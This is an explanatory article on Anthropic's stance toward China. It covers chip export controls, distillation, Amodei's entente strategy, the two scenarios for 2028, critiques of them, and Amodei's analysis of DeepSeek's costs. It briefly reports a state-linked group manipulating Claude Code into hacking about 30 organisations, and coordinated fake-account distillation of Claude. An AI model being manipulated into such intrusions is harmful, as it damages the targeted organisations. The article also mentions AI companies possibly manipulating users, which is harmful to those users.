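# Anthropic's Position on China and the National-Security Case for Leading in AI

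## What is Anthropic's position on China, in outline?

Anthropic is the American AI company that makes the Claude models. Since late 2024, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued that democratic countries must stay ahead of China's government in advanced AI. The company has asked the US government for tighter limits on AI chip sales to China, refuses to sell Claude to companies under Chinese control, and has published accusations against Chinese AI laboratories and hackers it links to the Chinese state. Critics say the position suits Anthropic's business and feeds an arms race.

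Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, led the group. Anthropic sells Claude by subscription, as a chatbot and a programming tool, and also lets other companies build Claude into their software. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). When the company listed its shares in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic most wants to keep out of China, invested in a private share sale alongside the listing, as did Google, according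 to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

### Weights, compute and chips

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, costs an enormous amount, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. This is why developers guard weights closely and why weight theft comes up in arguments about national security.

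Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Each round takes arithmetic on a vast number of weights, so they spread the work over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. A chip's usefulness for training therefore depends on how fast it calculates and how fast it transfers data.

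Models have improved fairly predictably as developers spent more compute and data on them, a pattern known as scaling laws. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, attributes most of the past gain in AI ability to greater compute. Better algorithms also help, and a laboratory short of chips has every reason to look for them, but Anthropic argues that finding them takes many experiments, which need compute too. After training, a model uses compute for every answer it gives (inference), so a chip shortage limits how many customers a laboratory can serve.

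Chip export controls are the US rules that forbid the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to certain countries, or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department brought in the present system in October 2022. Its first version caught a chip only if both of the speeds just described were above set limits, and Nvidia responded with a chip for China that calculated as fast as before but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test, which closed that route, and in December 2024 it extended the rules to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips rely on. Since then Washington has tightened some of the rules and loosened others. Four Nvidia chips come up again and again in the dispute:

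- H100: Nvidia's leading AI chip when the controls began, barred from China from the outset.
- H800: the version of the H100 with slower links between chips, legal to sell to China until the rules of October 2023.
- H20: a later chip for the Chinese market with much less calculating power but fast memory, which makes it better suited to running models than to training them.
- H200: an H100 with more and faster memory, which the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese buyers have.

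The controls govern the sale of chips but not remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad instead of buying the hardware. Anthropic cited a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their best models this way, on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Export controls can also apply to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic's newest models, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in releasing one of them (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

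### Distillation and open-weight models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. For example, a laboratory that wants its model to get better at fixing computer programs could send 100,000 broken programs to a stronger model, then train its own model to reproduce the corrections and explanations. The laboratory gains part of the stronger model's ability for a small part of the cost, without access to its weights.

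In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic called distillation "widely used and legitimate" and noted that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers. The company uses "distillation attack" to mean distillation done at scale, through false accounts and against the provider's terms. A single request looks much the same in both cases. According to Anthropic, an attack can be recognised by its pattern, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same skill.

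Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, adapt it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Moonshot, a laboratory in Beijing, released the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, and ChinaTechNews.com's *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) placed it above most of the models Anthropic and OpenAI then offered. Some in the American industry accused Anthropic of pushing the government against open models in general. Amodei replied that he objects to selling chips to China but not to open models as such. Open models do create commercial pressure, though. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that they trail closed models by only about four months.

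### The position in four parts

Anthropic holds that democracies should lead in AI, that China should be denied advanced chips, that companies under Chinese control should be denied Claude, and that misuse of Claude by people linked to hostile states should be made public.

Anthropic's fullest statement on leadership is its May 2026 paper, which describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and democracies write the rules for the technology. In the other, Chinese laboratories are at most a few months behind, and China's government deploys their models in its army, police and economy faster than its rivals do. Anthropic estimated the American lead at the time as "at least several months" and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. It wants the United States to lead because it expects AI to make surveillance and repression possible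 without large numbers of human enforcers, and new models to reach the battlefield within weeks. This position goes back to Amodei's "entente strategy" of October 2024, in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI and then uses it to bargain.

Anthropic says its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments, and that it respects the Chinese people and China's AI researchers. It also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, though it believes such talks go best when the United States is far ahead. That belief is important to its argument because it allows the company to present a lead and cooperation as parts of one plan, though Beijing may not see it that way.

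Anthropic thinks a lead in AI can be won or lost on chips. In its view, Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but are held back by a lack of compute. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* notes that Amodei argued for stronger export controls in a January 2025 article with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that came near American ones at lower cost, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, calling the controls more important than before. Anthropic now asks for measures on smuggling, remote access and chipmaking machines as well as chip sales. In November 2026 Amodei endorsed three bills before Congress, which The National's *Anthropic's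 Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists as the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to sell to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not offer Claude. Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or work with the intelligence services, wherever it operates and whatever its staff would prefer. It added that such companies could distil Claude to improve their own models and then compete with American and allied firms.

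The last part is exposure, meaning reports in which Anthropic describes misuse of Claude and says who it believes was responsible. In the best-known case, a group that the company calls Chinese state-sponsored manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and repeated the account in the prospectus for its share sale, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks involving more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, which it did not name. Those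 are sensible kinds of evidence, but most of the records belong to Anthropic, and outsiders have little way to check them.

The four parts depend on one another. A laboratory that cannot buy chips may try to rent them abroad or copy Claude's abilities instead of developing its own. If Anthropic refuses it as a customer, it can go through resellers and false accounts, which leaves Anthropic with only detection and publicity. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because training a model on millions of stolen answers takes chips too. By the same reasoning, whenever a Chinese model does well, the company can attribute the success to smuggled chips, rented chips or distillation, and call for tighter rules. That explanation may well be right in a given case, but because it is always available, the position is hard to refute from the performance of Chinese models alone.

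In the autumn of 2026, Amodei also began calling for the industry to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a plan that includes seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

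### What other American developers do

American developers commonly keep their services out of China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT or its other products there either, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in September 2025, and Google does not list mainland China among the places where it offers its Gemini models. Some people in China get around these limits and reach ChatGPT and Claude through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Open-weight models have no such limits, and anyone in China can download Meta's published Llama models.

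OpenAI and Google have condemned distillation too. Anthropic set itself apart in September 2025 by barring Chinese-owned companies even when they are based elsewhere. Until then, a Chinese group could use Claude through a subsidiary in another country. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* called the change a first for a major US AI company, and a commentator quoted in the Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) said it was the first time such a company had imposed a formal, public ban of this kind. Anthropic also stands out for how much of its public argument, in Amodei's essays and its own policy papers, concerns China.

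### Main events, October 2024 to December 2026

- October 2024: Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay that contains the entente strategy.
- January 2025: Amodei and Pottinger call for stronger chip controls, and Amodei publishes his essay on DeepSeek.
- 4 September 2025: Anthropic extends its ban on Chinese customers to companies under majority Chinese ownership anywhere.
- November 2025: Anthropic publishes its account of the hacking campaign against about 30 organisations.
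- January 2026: Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the risks of powerful AI.
- 23 February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation attacks.
- 14 May 2026: Anthropic publishes its paper on the two scenarios for 2028.
- June 2026: the Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic's newest models.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and calls for slower progress in AI.
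- 30 November 2026: Amodei outlines a law on frontier AI, endorses the three chip bills and announces a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model.
- December 2026: members of Congress negotiate over adding the chip bills to a defence bill that must pass by the end of the year, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported.

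## Why does Anthropic say democracies must lead in AI?

Anthropic expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power within a few years, and it fears what an authoritarian government would do with that power. Amodei developed the argument in three essays between October 2024 and June 2026, and Anthropic presented it to policymakers in its 2028 paper.

### The entente strategy

Most of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the good AI could do in medicine, mental health and poor countries. He is less hopeful about peace and government. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy as he expects it to favour health, because it will also help governments spread propaganda and watch their citizens. He recalls that American policymakers once believed trade would liberalise China, but it did not.

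Amodei wants democracies to be ahead when "powerful AI" arrives. He means a model that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a task, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, or take much longer.

Under the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, builds quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. This gives the coalition a clear but possibly temporary advantage. It uses that advantage to gain military superiority (Amodei's "stick") while offering to share the benefits of powerful AI with any country that supports its efforts to promote democracy (his "carrot"). He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared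 civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the contest and taking the same bargain. Amodei took the name "entente" from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research institute.

Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell. He admits that this would be very difficult, and he does not explain in any detail how a temporary lead becomes a permanent one. He also hopes that democracies would use their AI to get uncensored information past autocrats, and he imagines giving every dissident an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. China's government could reasonably see this as a threat to its survival, which makes it less likely to accept the offer of a share in AI's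 benefits.

### Who might abuse powerful AI

In January 2026 Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a 38-page sequel to the earlier essay. Amodei argues that autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people are often unwilling to go beyond a certain point. AI would remove that limit. He worries about swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that reads all of a country's communications, propaganda fitted to each person, and AI that advises rulers on strategy.

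Amodei ranks China's government first among possible abusers of AI because it combines advanced AI, autocracy and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI industries come next, because AI tools need so few operators that an elected government could use them to get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army or intelligence services on its own people. Amodei thinks some of those safeguards are already eroding. Below democracies he places undemocratic countries that host large data centres, which they could seize, and then AI companies, which could use their products to manipulate millions of users. He acknowledges that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to give this last warning.

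Amodei still wants to arm democracies with AI, but he would forbid them from using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and would allow autonomous weapons only with great caution.

Amodei also considers whether nuclear deterrence or other countries' own AI could make a Chinese lead less dangerous than he fears. He doubts that deterrence would hold, since powerful AI might find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He argues that countries could defend themselves with their own AI only if it were about as good as the attacker's, and that it may not be. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so a leader could pull further and further ahead.

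Even a balance of power would not satisfy Amodei, because each autocracy could still use AI to repress its own people. This is a serious problem for his strategy. Denying China chips can only delay that repression, and he expects China to make its own chips in a few years. To prevent the repression altogether, the coalition would have to persuade China's government to give up such uses of AI, or outlast that government. Amodei proposes an international taboo on the worst uses, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity.

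In the essay, Amodei also gives a safety reason for the delay. He accepts that building AI carefully conflicts with staying ahead of autocracies, but argues that if chip controls hold the autocracies back, democracies will have a buffer they can use for safety work while still winning comfortably.

### The coalition in 2026

By June 2026 the entente had become a more detailed plan. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares powerful AI to nuclear weapons and suggests it may matter even more. A country with 100 million virtual geniuses could put 10 million each on military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. He writes that an army three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

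Members of his coalition would share chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend each other, share AI's benefits and cooperate on unemployment. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world.

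In 2024, Amodei asked countries that wanted to join to support a strategy to promote democracy. He now asks them to follow rules on how they use AI, and says each would keep full authority over its own affairs. A government that is not fully democratic could in principle join, but the Chinese government would first have to dismantle much of its surveillance state.

Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University object in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that the plan ties technical standards to ideology. They also point out that Amodei wants to ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, although the danger does not stop at national borders. They describe the ban fairly, but Amodei also asks for rules that would put all such weapons under the oversight of courts, legislatures and senior commanders. Those rules would do more to protect a country's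 own constitution than to protect people abroad.

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its 2028 paper while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip exports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic cautions that calling the competition a race can wrongly suggest a finish line, because it expects the contest to continue. It sees four fronts:

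- Intelligence: who develops the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: who makes the best use of AI in business and government.
- Global distribution: whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on.
- Resilience: who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval.

Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front, but it warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by using them faster and selling them more cheaply. It leaves resilience for another time. The two scenarios follow from what Washington does:

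| | The US and its allies lead | China is close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Washington acts on smuggling, foreign data centres, chipmaking machines and distillation | The loopholes stay open and Washington loosens chip controls |
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months and growing, so China matches a 2028 model only in 2029 or 2030 | A few months |
| Hacking | Defenders use better AI to keep Chinese hackers out | China's military hackers get into more critical infrastructure in most countries |
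| World market | American AI supports the global economy, and Chinese firms sell mainly to a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread cheap models, especially in poorer countries |
| Rules | Democracies set them and gain leverage over Beijing | Authoritarian governments shape them |

In the better scenario, Anthropic expects the democracies' lead to reinforce itself, because a stronger coalition attracts more allies and customers, which strengthen it further. Anthropic offers three kinds of evidence for the danger in the worse scenario. In Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, the security services already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human agents could not manage. The Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned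 vehicles. And in April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government would have had it first.

In its introduction to the paper, Anthropic describes the worse scenario as one where Chinese firms catch up with America and even overtake it. But in the scenario itself, they are still a few months behind, close to where Anthropic thought they were in May 2026. The situation gets worse by 2028 mainly because China uses and sells its models more widely. The paper therefore depends heavily on the claim that China would be better than the United States at putting AI to use.

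### The argument step by step

Together, the essays and the 2028 paper amount to this argument:

1. Powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years. (Empirical)
2. A country that is well ahead in AI can quickly turn its lead into military and economic power, and can use its models to extend the lead. (Empirical)
3. Powerful AI will let governments repress people without human enforcers, which will make repression deeper and harder to end. (Empirical)
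4. China's government is the authoritarian government best placed to build powerful AI, and it would use it for repression at home and power abroad. (Empirical, including a judgement about its intentions)
5. It is much better for democracies to hold the strongest AI than for China's government to match or overtake them, even though democracies may abuse AI too. (Value judgement)
6. By acting now, the United States and its allies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. (Empirical)
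7. That lead is worth its cost in lost trade, poorer relations with China and other risks. (Value judgement that depends on facts about the costs)

Therefore, democracies should act now to secure the lead.

Anthropic writes much less about the strategy's downsides than about the danger of democracies falling behind. Someone could share its fear of AI-powered autocracy and still reject the conclusion that democracies must lead, because they think a lead would not prevent that outcome or that pursuing one would do too much damage.

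### Does the deadline keep moving?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the 2028 paper about two weeks after it appeared, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. Ding studies how technologies spread through economies and armies, and ChinAI translates Chinese writing on AI. He compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and objects that its deadline keeps moving. In January 2025, Amodei described a choice between a world with one AI superpower and a world with two, and he expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. The new paper is about 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people in the field have always put such AI two years away.

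The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, which could mean earlier. But Amodei's essays show his expected date moving later. He wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI might come as early as 2026, and in June 2026 that it was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two.

Amodei points instead to what models can do. In January 2026 he cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a person about four hours. Three years earlier, he wrote, AI could barely write a line of code. Progress that fast makes his forecast hard to dismiss, though it does not show which year powerful AI will arrive.

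The arrival date of powerful AI matters because the drawbacks of chip controls grow over time. Ding warns that controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips and build supply chains that later controls cannot reach. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, those drawbacks become larger and the benefits smaller. Amodei replies that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever America sells it, so he would refuse to sell even if powerful AI were much further away. But he also thinks controls can hold China back for only a few years. If powerful AI comes after that, the delay will have ended before it was most needed, so his case for acting now still depends on powerful AI arriving soon.

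### How fast would AI change an army or an economy?

Anthropic claims that a government could put a new AI ability onto the battlefield in "weeks, not years". Ding disagrees. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity changed armies over decades, more through communications, transport and logistics than through dramatic new weapons. Anthropic's source for "weeks" was a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shortened to weeks, but Ding argues that people have overstated the role of AI in drones there.

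He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than America. Alibaba and other Chinese companies run large cloud services, yet Chinese businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. He finds that China also trails the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its army and its industry. This evidence is a strong objection to the worse 2028 scenario, in which China gains more from slightly weaker models because it uses them better.

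Amodei accepts that technology spreads slowly and that some businesses will take years to adopt AI. But he says this only delays the effects, because companies are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology and startups will either help slow firms or replace them. He makes this argument about jobs, however, and armies are different because a startup can't replace a slow one.

A better reply is that AI may speed up its own spread. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories and learn new ways of working, and a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work itself. If models also help to build their successors, a small lead could grow quickly. One reader commented beneath Ding's article that he had dismissed this possibility too easily. Ding concedes that self-improving AI could be different, but he doubts that it would remove the need for organisations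 to change. His example is an OpenAI project in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which it could work. This was one small experiment with early tools, so it cannot settle how more capable systems would spread.

Amodei has changed his mind about AI self-improvement. In 2024 he thought AI would probably help build better AI, but the effect would be smaller than people imagined because experiments, data, laws and human habits would still limit progress. By January 2026 he thought a model might build its successor on its own within one or two years. Axios reported that month that AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. But the limits he described in 2024 still apply to anything AI has to do in the physical world,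 so a country's models could improve quickly while its factories, ships and soldiers changed slowly.

The estimate of "weeks" is therefore most believable for tasks done entirely by computer. Hackers could use a better model almost at once, and a police force that already has cameras and data could soon use the model to search that data. Ding accepts that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the government early access to a model like Mythos, though he finds the rules unclear and is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. For drones and other hardware, his history of slow adoption is a better guide. Slow adoption would also limit what democracies could gain from a lead of one or two years.

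### Are there only two possible worlds?

Ding rejects the idea that the world must choose between democratic AI under American leadership and worldwide authoritarian AI. He takes surveillance seriously but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression spreading around the world. Many people once thought the internet would make countries democratic, but it did not free China, Russia or Iran. He cites Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who study internet governance, for the view that Chinese internet technology is equally unlikely to make free countries repressive. He adds that American and Chinese AI are already mixed. For example, Perplexity, an American AI search company, has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a version of DeepSeek's R1 with the censorship removed.

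Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical and uses them to show what policy could change, but they leave out some likely possibilities. China could catch up using its own chips even if Washington tightened its controls, or fail to make good use of its models even if Washington loosened them. America could also keep a long lead and abuse it, which is the danger Amodei ranked second in January. Anthropic leaves that danger out of the 2028 paper, in which it is trying to persuade the American government.

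Current Affairs, an American magazine of politics and culture, attacks the value judgement. In an article reposted as *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, it accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objects to his arming an American military that it considers aggressive. It argues that authoritarianism concerns how a government treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether that government is aggressive abroad. Amodei says that the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-powered repression.

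Distinguishing repression at home from conquest abroad is useful because they call for different responses, but a government can be both authoritarian and aggressive. Anthropic cites Chinese hacking of foreign companies and governments, and exports of surveillance technology that help other autocrats. It supports these fears better than the fear that China would use AI to dominate the world.

### Anthropic's caveats

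Anthropic expresses respect for the Chinese people and hope for peaceful relations, and Amodei denies any animus towards China. He says he worries most about China because of what its government can do and already does, and notes that the Chinese people have no voice in its actions. The distinction between the government and the people matters morally, but chip controls affect Chinese companies, universities and researchers as well as the government.

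His offer to share the benefits of AI also has conditions. The benefits in the June 2026 essay include faster drug approvals and help for developing countries, but mostly within the coalition. A poor country outside the coalition could lose some of them because of how its rulers use AI.

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety "when possible", and warns that a close contest would make both sides less careful. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but sees some chance of an agreement on biological weapons, since dictators do not want massive terrorist attacks either. Ding welcomes Anthropic's support for talks but argues that tighter chip controls will undermine them. For example, the United States and China might one day want to use features built into chips to check that each was keeping an agreement, which would be harder if China had learned to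 distrust American chips. Ding accepts that the controls may be justified despite this drawback, but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge it.

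## How did Anthropic respond to DeepSeek?

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, in January 2025. Both were open-weight. Amodei had called for stronger chip controls earlier that January, and he now had to explain how a Chinese lab had come so close to the American ones despite the existing controls.

### What DeepSeek released

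V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion at a time, because its "mixture of experts" design sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. DeepSeek also saved memory by compressing the model's record of the words it has already processed. It overlapped calculation with data transfer, so the slow links between its H800 chips caused little delay.

DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek found V3 comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips for similar or worse results, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). But DeepSeek's cost figure covers one successful training run, and the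 company said the figure left out earlier research and trial experiments.

To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which was trained without human-written examples of reasoning and was rewarded only for reaching the correct answer in the right format. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further training to produce R1. R1 arrived four months after OpenAI introduced o1, its own model of this kind, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

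On Monday 27 January 2025, investors sold technology shares around the world, and Nvidia lost $592.7 billion in market value, according to Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). By then, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Nvidia's share price had rested on the belief that better AI would need ever more of its best chips. DeepSeek's model could run on less advanced chips, according to Nolan's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is threatening Nvidia’s AI dominance* (2025), which put that belief in doubt.

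### Why cheaper models need more chips

Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". Two days after the sell-off, he published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which he uses three features of AI development to explain his reaction.

He starts with scaling laws. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important programming tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

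Developers also keep finding what Amodei calls compute multipliers, ideas that produce the same result with less compute. With a 2x multiplier, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei says every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x. Smarter models are so valuable to companies that they spend the same amount, or more, on training a better one. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) similarly argued that companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips could use DeepSeek's discoveries to train even more powerful models.

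Amodei's last point was about reinforcement learning. Until 2023, developers mostly improved models by training them on more internet text. In 2024 they began to add a second stage, which used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Spending on this stage was still so low that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a while, any company with a strong pretrained model could make a good reasoning model. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, as the leading companies spent hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars on the second stage.

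This is why R1 impressed him less than V3. He thought R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1, and guessed that it had cost very little once V3 existed. He was right about the cost, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000, about 5% of V3's, although that figure excludes preparatory work on a smaller model. But Amodei does not mention R1-Zero, whose results suggested that a laboratory could teach a model to reason without worked examples from people or a stronger model. That matters a good deal if the aim is to keep the ability from spreading.

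### Was V3's low cost normal?

Amodei objected to the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he wrote, was a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Anthropic had not used a larger model to train it. The right question was therefore whether V3 was unusually cheap beside a model that cost tens of millions. His calculation has three steps:

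1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls about 4x a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 9 to 12 months old, counting from its training, so an equally good model should by now cost 3 to 4 times less.
2. V3 is about 2x worse than the American models on the scaling curve. In other words, an American laboratory could have matched V3 for about half of what it spent on its own better model.
3. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so a V3 that cost 8 times less than an American model from a year earlier would be exactly "on trend".

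Both inputs are rough. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by about 1.68x a year. He thought progress had sped up since, noted that the 2020 figure left out hardware improvements, and guessed that the rate was now 4x. He didn't explain how he arrived at the 2x, which he called generous to DeepSeek. The table shows how many times cheaper V3 should have been than a year-old American model under other assumptions.

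| Yearly fall in cost | V3 as good as the American models | V3 1.5x worse | V3 2x worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 3x | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 4x | 4 | 6 | 8 |

If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost 3.6 to 9 times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is roughly on trend under Amodei's assumptions. If costs fall by only 1.68x a year, V3 was ahead of the trend across that whole range. In the case most favorable to DeepSeek, where V3 equalled Sonnet and Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was about five times cheaper than that trend predicts, which would have been a breakthrough.

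Amodei also describes V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Over that period, rather than a full year, a 4x yearly fall in cost and a 2x quality gap imply a cost 4.5 to 6.3 times lower, not 8 times.

The most flattering case is unlikely, because DeepSeek itself reported that V3 trailed Sonnet slightly on software engineering and did worse on simple factual questions in English. V3 was probably near the trend or somewhat ahead of it. Amodei's claim that it was "on-trend at best" goes further than his numbers justify.

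A separate estimate supports DeepSeek's account of its training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives general formulas for the compute a model needs based on its size and training data. For V3, the formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported, which makes a hidden, much larger training run less likely. The estimate does not test how good V3 was for the money, the part of Amodei's calculation most open to dispute.

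### Fifty thousand chips, and then millions

Amodei also argued that DeepSeek had far more chips than its headline figure suggested. Reports said it had 50,000 from Nvidia's "Hopper" generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. He valued them at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many. Training V3 took about 4% of that number. Companies use the rest of their chips to test ideas and to train models that fail or are never released, so he concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories.

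The estimate of 50,000 chips came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, and Amodei acknowledged that it might be wrong. He also corrected his earlier statement in interviews that all 50,000 were H100s. He wrote that any H100s must have been smuggled, but noted that Nvidia considered DeepSeek's work fully compliant with the export controls.

On this basis he denied that the controls had failed. In his view, Washington never meant the controls to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, since smugglers can hide $1 billion in trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. This is a reasonable account of what enforcement can achieve, but it is lenient, because the rules did forbid the sale of even a single H100.

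He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would certainly have the chips. The future then depended on whether China would have them too:

- In a bipolar world, both countries have such AI. Amodei doubted that the balance would last, because China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and already has a large industrial base. It could end up leading "not just for AI but for everything".
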